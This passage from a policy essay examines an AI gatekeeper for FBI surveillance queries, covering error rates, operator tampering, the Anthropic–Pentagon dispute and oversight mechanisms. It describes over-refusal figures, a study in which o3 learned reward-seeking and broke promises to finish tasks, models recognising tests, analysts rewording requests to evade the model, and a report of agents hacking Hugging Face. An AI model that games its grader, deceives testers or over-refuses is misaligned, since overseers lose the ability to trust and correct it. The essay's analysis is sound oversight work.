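| Groschupp and colleagues | Judge app permissions | 6 models, 12 clear requests | 0–3 of 6 unnecessary requests | None of 6 necessary requests |
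| Klisura and colleagues | Guard databases, with a separate checker | 4 models, about 55,000 questions | 5–16% of improper requests | 9–23% of refusals were wrong |
| Almheiri and colleagues | Apply staff roles | Llama 3.1 8B, one of several small models | 25.8% of improper requests | 19.5% of proper requests |

### Committees that read written reasons

Data access committees, which decide whether researchers may use genetic and health records, are among the closest human counterparts to the gatekeeper. Applicants explain their purpose in writing, and the committee can ask them to justify the specific data they request. In a survey reported in *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, all members considered each request in 37% of committees, while a single member handled it in 11%. About 17% of committees received more than 100 requests a month,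 a workload that makes automation appealing.

Committee members interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* liked the prospect of faster and more consistent decisions, but all rejected full automation. They doubted that software could understand the ethical and cultural setting in which people had given their data. They had some stake in this, since the software would replace their own judgement, but their concern about missing context is sound.

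Models can already do part of this work. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, GPT-4.1 read consent forms from clinical trials to find the conditions on reusing patients' data, and was about 82% accurate at its best setting. That accuracy would be useful for pointing a reviewer to the right paragraph, but much too low for releasing records without a reviewer. Reading a consent form is also easier than judging an analyst's suspicion, because the form usually contains the answer.

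### Why most refusals could be wrong

If improper requests were rare, most of the requests a gatekeeper refused would be proper, even if its error rates were low. Suppose analysts make 10,000 requests, of which 100 are improper, and the gatekeeper blocks 90% of the improper requests and 2% of the proper ones. It would then block 90 improper requests and 198 proper ones, so only about 31% of its refusals would be correct.

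The table shows how much this depends on the number of improper requests.

| Improper requests in 10,000 | Rightly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Share of refusals that are right | Improper requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 200 | 8% | 2 |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% | 100 |

The top row may be closest to the FBI's current situation, since auditors found that about one in 500 declared US-person queries lacked a sufficient factual basis. But lawyers had already approved the audited queries, so the share of improper requests before any review could be considerably higher.

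When most refusals are wrong, people stop taking them seriously. A supervisor who hears appeals from the middle row would be right to overrule the gatekeeper about two times in three. After a few months she might start approving appeals without reading them closely, and the 90 improper requests would begin to get through. She would do better to have each refusal include the part of the standard that the request failed, so that she could check that point.

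Overall accuracy is as misleading here as it was for privileged emails. The gatekeeper in the middle row is right 97.9% of the time, but one that approved every request would be right 99% of the time.

### The same request on another day

Models do not always give the same answer twice, which is a problem for an AI gatekeeper because consistency is one of its attractions. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

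Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, and the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed. A gatekeeper that reads text might therefore be more reliable. But each test question has one clear answer, unlike many requests to search Americans' messages.

Inconsistency gives analysts a reason to keep trying. If an improper request has a 10% chance of approval and each try is independent, the chance of at least one approval in ten tries is

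1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65,

or about 65%. Real tries would not be fully independent, because some requests are bad in ways the model nearly always notices. Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, and the agent that leaked in 32.5% of tasks on the first run leaked at least once in 46.0%. Independent runs with the same leak rate on every task would have produced about 86%. But those were repeats of the same instructions. An analyst could change her wording after each refusal, which might give her better odds than simply asking again.

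Allowing one resubmission would be a reasonable compromise, since banning it would be unfair to analysts with proper requests. In the example with 100 improper requests, again assuming independence, a second try would reduce the number of wrongly blocked requests from 198 to about 4 but raise the number of improper approvals from 10 to 19. After a second refusal, a person would review both versions and decide.

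The limit should apply to the search and not only to the analyst, because otherwise a colleague could ask for the aid worker's messages the next morning. The gatekeeper would also have to recognise a reworded request as the same one, which it could do by comparing the email address, case number and dates. If only the wording has changed, it could return its earlier answer without running the model again.

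None of this works unless the log includes refused attempts. If earlier versions of a request described the aid worker as a witness, then as a relative of the broker, then as a possible supplier, an auditor has good reason to doubt the version the gatekeeper approved, however convincing it is. Determined users can still persuade current models to break their rules, so the mechanical limits on what the gatekeeper releases should not depend on the model's judgement.

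### Learning to please the grader

Developers often train models through reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn the task or learn what scores well, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies the same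 test and compared their behaviour.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular editing tool, and then found that it could finish the job only with that tool. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the job, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it had learned about the grader's rewards.

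A gatekeeper trained on its operator's approval could develop the same weakness. Suppose FBI supervisors score its decisions, and engineers train it to get better scores. Since almost all complaints would come from analysts, supervisors would probably mark down wrongful refusals more often than wrongful approvals. The model could then learn to base its decisions on what it predicts a supervisor would approve. Those decisions would follow the query standard in quiet periods but perhaps not in the week after an attack, when supervisors want answers quickly.

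The experiment does not show that this would happen. It used models without the safety training that companies normally add, and mostly tested them on programming tasks. The researchers also changed the models' beliefs through further training, so a memo from a new director might not have the same effect. Still, the experiment is a good reason to have people outside the operator score the gatekeeper's decisions against the written standard, including a sample of approvals that nobody complained about.

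Models' ability to recognise tests also makes it harder to test a gatekeeper with planted requests. Højmark and colleagues reproduce examples of models recognising a test and choosing the answer they predicted the evaluators wanted. A gatekeeper that recognised planted requests might refuse them all and approve real ones more readily. Auditors would need to copy the style, timing and case details of real requests, and send them through ordinary analysts' accounts.

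### What laboratory tests leave out

These experiments use invented people and situations that an outsider can understand from a short description. Guo and colleagues kept a private detail only if three simulated reviewers, with strict, moderate and relaxed views on privacy, all agreed that sharing it would be wrong. This makes the scoring more dependable, but it removes the borderline cases that would take up much of a gatekeeper's time. An intelligence case may also depend on classified facts. If the broker's network uses "blankets" as a code word for rifles, the aid worker's thank-you note means something different, and a model that lacked this information would withhold it.

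The experiments also have no real consequences. If a real gatekeeper refused a proper request, an investigation could stall, and an official might have to explain the refusal to a congressional committee. Such mistakes would create strong pressure to make the gatekeeper less strict.

The FBI could run a more realistic test by giving a model old requests that lawyers have already audited, without letting it control anything. The main difficulty is that recent failures are rare. In the year after RISAA, lawyers reviewed 9,089 declared queries and found only 18 that lacked a factual basis. If the model caught 16 of those 18, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. Violations from before 2022 would provide many more examples, although a large share came from a few enormous batches.

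Even this test would not show how people adapt. FBI staff wrote those old requests for human readers. Once they were writing for a model, they would learn which phrases got requests approved and teach them to new colleagues, much as police officers learned what Flock's filter would let through. A gatekeeper that did well in its first month could be much easier to satisfy by its third year, even if its software had not changed. Auditors would therefore have to keep testing it with requests written in the staff's current style.

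## Who can change the gatekeeper

The agency that runs an AI gatekeeper can loosen it for everyone at once by editing its instructions or installing a different model, while analysts who learn which phrases work still have to get past it one request at a time. Many changes will be proper, because engineers have to fix faults and Congress sometimes rewrites the rules. But a harmful change can look like routine maintenance, and the people whose messages it exposes will not hear about it.

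### What an operator could alter

The table lists six things an agency could change, with an example of each from the aid worker's case.

| What changes | Example | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A new line tells the model that any message from a target is a sufficient factual basis | Auditors who compare the text with the approved version |
| Model version | An upgraded model reads "reasonably likely" more loosely | Auditors who send both versions the same test requests |
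| Training | Engineers retrain the model on scores from FBI supervisors | Outsiders who test it repeatedly, though they may miss a subtle change |
| Data connections | Someone copies the messages into a second database that analysts can search directly | Nobody, if auditors know only about the first database |
| Logs | The software stops recording refused drafts | An auditor who expects to see refusals and finds none |
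| Written rules | Agency lawyers classify reading a message as "processing" | The FISC, when it reviews the procedures |

Analysts would often be the first to notice that the gatekeeper had become less strict, since more of their requests would go through, but few would have a reason to complain.

Adding the second database is probably the most dangerous of these changes, because the gatekeeper would still pass every test. The NSA's block on unapproved phone numbers had this weakness in 2009, when the agency's compliance office did not know about one of the call databases.

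Testing is much better at catching a general loosening than a narrow one. Suppose auditors keep a set of 500 forbidden requests for testing, and the old model wrongly approved 50 of them while the new one approves 75. If the two models were equally strict, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. But if the new model is lenient only towards one kind of request, and that kind makes up one request in 1,000, a random set of 500 test requests has a 61% chance of containing none.

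### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In 2026 the US government and one of its AI suppliers publicly disputed who sets the limits on a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supplied intelligence and defence agencies since 2024. Its terms let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

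Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also thought Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". A gatekeeper could fail the same way by running a wider search than the analyst justified.

The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei for the department, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic has said that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two limits concern broad areas of use.

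The objection to a company veto is reasonable because voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an official trying to stop an attack should not have to wait for a supplier's approval. But the Pentagon could have avoided such a veto by choosing another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. In a statement that day, he said the label was reserved for US adversaries and had never been applied to an American company.

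President Trump responded on 27 February by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, including work unrelated to defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says that neither the department nor the White House had contacted the company directly about the state of the talks. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting off Claude within days.

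OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". He apologised for the memo after it leaked. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised the same concerns.

### Two courts and two answers

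The government used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he labelled it a danger.

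The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, two to one, under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read that law to cover any supplier that might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public views on AI. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" such manipulation of Claude's design, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

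Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The California ruling has set aside one label, but as of December 2026 the other still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

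The courts also looked at how a supplier could change a model an agency already uses. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The appeals court replied that the department needs new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each one in training.

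A court could approve a fixed version of an AI gatekeeper with some confidence that its supplier would not secretly change it. But the FBI would want a better model after a year or two, and the court would then have to examine the replacement from the beginning.

### Which limits survive a new supplier

A limit on surveillance can come from a supplier's contract, from refusals the supplier trained into its model, or from the law. The Pentagon dispute shows how easily an agency can remove the first two.

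Contract terms last only as long as the contract, and both rulings left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. Even before the break, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its surveillance term. It also could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have learned of a violation only if someone told it.

The contract term might not have protected the aid worker anyway, because searching for one American who wrote to a foreign target is not obviously mass surveillance. Searching for every American aid worker in the region comes much closer. An AI gatekeeper has to decide cases like hers every day, and a phrase in a supplier's contract is too broad to settle them.

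Trained refusals are harder to evade because they work even when nobody from the company is watching. But they are specific to one model, so if the FBI switched to another company's model, it would get the refusals that company had trained instead.

Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this. The fix was sensible, but it shows that a supplier will adjust a model's limits when an important customer has a good reason, and an intelligence agency could usually give one.

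Legal limits survive a change of supplier because they bind the agency. But agency lawyers interpret them, often in secret, and Congress can change them or let them lapse. They also depend on someone detecting violations. An AI gatekeeper could help detect violations, but only if its operator has not quietly altered it.

It would probably be best to put the standard in law or court-approved procedures and require every model to pass the same tests before it controls any data. A new supplier's model would then be bound by the same limits as the old one. Otherwise, an agency could choose the most permissive model and describe the change as a routine purchase.

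### Models that refuse unlawful orders

Some legal scholars want the model itself to resist illegal orders. O'Keefe and co-authors proposed in 2025 that advanced AI agents should have a general duty to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the proposal as saying that developers should design agents to reject illegal actions, even ones that would serve the people the agents work for.

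The proposal draws on the law that governs human agents. An employee who breaks the law on the boss's orders is still responsible, which makes it harder for the boss to profit by delegating illegal work. An FBI analyst told to run an improper search can refuse or report it to the Inspector General, whereas a model trained only to obey would run the search every time.

A gatekeeper meant to follow the law would need access to it, and surveillance law is often secret. The FISC's March 2026 ruling on filter tools, which the government has not published, may determine whether narrowing a list of results counts as a query. A model trained only on public sources could allow an illegal search or refuse a legal one. The operator could give it the secret rulings, but could also leave out an inconvenient one or add a memo in which its own lawyers explain the ruling away.

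*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises a different concern, that laws written for people may permit actions that are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at the speed and scale of software. An analyst's lawful search for one American has a limited effect. A system could write a separate, plausible reason to search for every American who has ever written to a target, and each search might be legal even though Congress probably never imagined them all together. Legal concepts such as intent are also hard to apply to software, which is a problem here because the query standard starts with the searcher's purpose.

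A law-following model would not have settled the Pentagon dispute either. Hegseth was already asking for every lawful use, and Anthropic objected that the law allows too much.

### Models that accept human control

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, released on 14 September 2026, would require the company's models never to resist correction or shutdown. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the models would also have to treat any breach of the code as a failure, so that they do not go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the matter urgent because about 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in hacking the software platform Hugging Face in July. Microsoft asked for public comments on the 37-page draft, which is meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft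 unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

Microsoft's draft code sets limits on its AI models' obedience. *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the code absolutely bans helping with cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and deepfakes, and ranks above a user's wishes. The code also forbids models to use deception or collusion to stop authorised people from steering, changing or shutting them down.

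The two positions are therefore compatible in most cases. A model can refuse to run an illegal search and still let its operator switch it off. The positions conflict when an authorised official orders a change that would make the gatekeeper approve illegal searches. Under Microsoft's approach, the model should not resist the change. A law-following model would refuse the later illegal searches, but retraining might already have removed its tendency to refuse.

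An AI gatekeeper needs some independence from its operator and some openness to correction. If it approved whatever its operator ordered, it would give the aid worker no protection from the operator. But an AI that resisted correction might misread a rule and block urgent searches, with nobody able to repair it. Even software that doesn't resist correction can stay broken for years, as the FBI's faulty deletion software did.

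The gatekeeper should be able to refuse a request, report the refusal and record the reason. It should never hide its actions, alter its log or interfere with engineers who are replacing it. The surrounding system should keep the data locked whenever the gatekeeper is off. If analysts can search the database directly during an outage, anyone who can switch off the gatekeeper can bypass it.

### Who may override a refusal

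People still need a way to overrule a wrong refusal, particularly in an emergency. The analyst's supervisor is a poor choice to do this, because the supervisor usually wants the same answer as the analyst. The supplier is also a poor choice, because it knows little about the case and has no public authority.

A senior government lawyer outside the investigation could have the power to override the gatekeeper. Each override should cover one request, name the lawyer who approved it and go automatically to the FISC. The lawyer could act within minutes if someone's life were in danger, and the court could review the decision the next morning.

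The lawyer should not be able to change the gatekeeper's general rules. If she overrules it in the aid worker's case, the analyst sees those messages and the next request still gets the usual scrutiny. But if she can edit its instructions, a change made for one emergency may loosen every later decision. The FISC already approves each agency's query procedures, so it could approve the gatekeeper's instructions at the same time. Any official responsible for the system should be able to shut it down or make it stricter immediately, but loosening it should require the court's approval.

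Most refusals may well be mistakes, so a high number of overrides would not prove abuse. The court would learn more by reading a random sample of overrides than by setting a monthly limit on them.

### The watchdogs that would check it

Congress gave PCLOB, the federal privacy board, five seats, and the board needs three members to conduct official business. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one Republican. The board could no longer vote, so its 2026 report on Section 702 came from the staff.

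The government argued in court that PCLOB belongs to the executive branch, that Congress had not restricted the president's power to remove its members, and that the Constitution lets him remove such officials. There is a democratic case for this power, because voters can hold a president responsible for the executive branch only if he controls it. But the board's job is to examine surveillance by agencies that answer to the same president. A trial judge ruled for two of the removed members in May 2025, and an appeals court put that ruling on hold that summer.

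The staff report, which is detailed and often critical of the FBI's records, shows that much of the board's work can continue without a quorum. But staff cannot vote on recommendations, and they lack the standing of Senate-confirmed members. If an agency refused to show them a gatekeeper's instructions, they would have little power to insist.

In 2025 the FBI also closed its Office of Internal Auditing, which it had created in 2020 after serious errors in surveillance applications, and moved the work into its Inspection Division. It presented this as a reorganisation that would keep the audits going. That could work, since the division already inspects field offices and could check searches during the same visits. But specialists in the query rules may spend more of their time on other inspections, which outsiders would find hard to see. Under either arrangement, the auditors work for the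 FBI director, whose staff they audit.

The FISC is better protected from this kind of pressure. The Chief Justice selects its members from among federal judges, and the president cannot dismiss them. But the court relies mostly on the government for information. The NSA gave it wrong descriptions of the alert list for more than two years, so making the judges responsible for a gatekeeper would achieve little unless they also received information directly from the system.

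### Keys and signatures

A signed version of the gatekeeper would let the court detect an unapproved change, as the receipts do in Duddu and He's prototype. Engineers would use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code that changes if even a single comma in the file does. The court would sign the codes for the model, its instructions, its settings and the list of databases it may open. Each time the gatekeeper started, a secure chip would recalculate the codes and compare them with the signed ones.

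The signature would show that the system is the one the court approved, but not that approving it was wise. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. So the court would need test results and information about the training before it signed, and it should treat both as incomplete evidence.

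Encryption could keep unsigned versions of the gatekeeper from reading the data. An office outside the agency could hold a key to the data and release that key only to a signed version. Someone at the FBI could still write looser instructions, but the altered system could not decrypt the messages. As with any split-key arrangement, the keyholder's independence matters more than the number of keys, so a court would offer more protection than an office whose head the president can dismiss at will.

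The data would have to be encrypted from the moment it arrives. If the FBI received readable messages from an email company and encrypted them later, someone could keep a readable copy and search that instead. An outside keyholder also creates practical problems, such as nobody being available at three in the morning. A reasonable answer would be a sealed emergency key that two officials must open together, with immediate notice to the court.

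### Logs and reports that reach the court

Sending the log to the court would make it harder for the agency to rewrite the record. The software could link the entries in a chain, calculating a code for each one from its contents and the code before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the code for entry number n. Suppose the analyst calls the aid worker a witness in the first draft, the gatekeeper refuses it, and the analyst calls her a supplier in the next draft. If someone later deletes the first draft, every code after it changes. The agency could recalculate the whole chain to hide this, so the system should send the latest code to the court every day. The new chain would then not match the codes the court already held.

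This protects only what the gatekeeper records. If an analyst read the broker's mailbox in another program, those records would not show it. The FISC also has too few staff to read every entry, so it would need a security-cleared auditor to examine a sample and follow up on strange patterns.

A duty to report changes is the easiest of these remedies to adopt, and versions of it already exist. The FBI, for example, has promised to tell the FISC if it switches its drop-down filter back on. But officials report only what they recognise as important. The staff who set up the NSA's alert list thought the approval rule did not apply to it, so they saw nothing to report.

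The duty should therefore apply to any change in the signed codes, whether or not the agency considers it significant. A busy engineering team might make such a change every week, and judges who receive 52 technical notices a year will probably stop reading them closely, so each notice should list the past requests that the old and new versions decided differently. If the old version refused the request for the aid worker's messages and the new one approves it, a judge can ask the FBI why without understanding the model.
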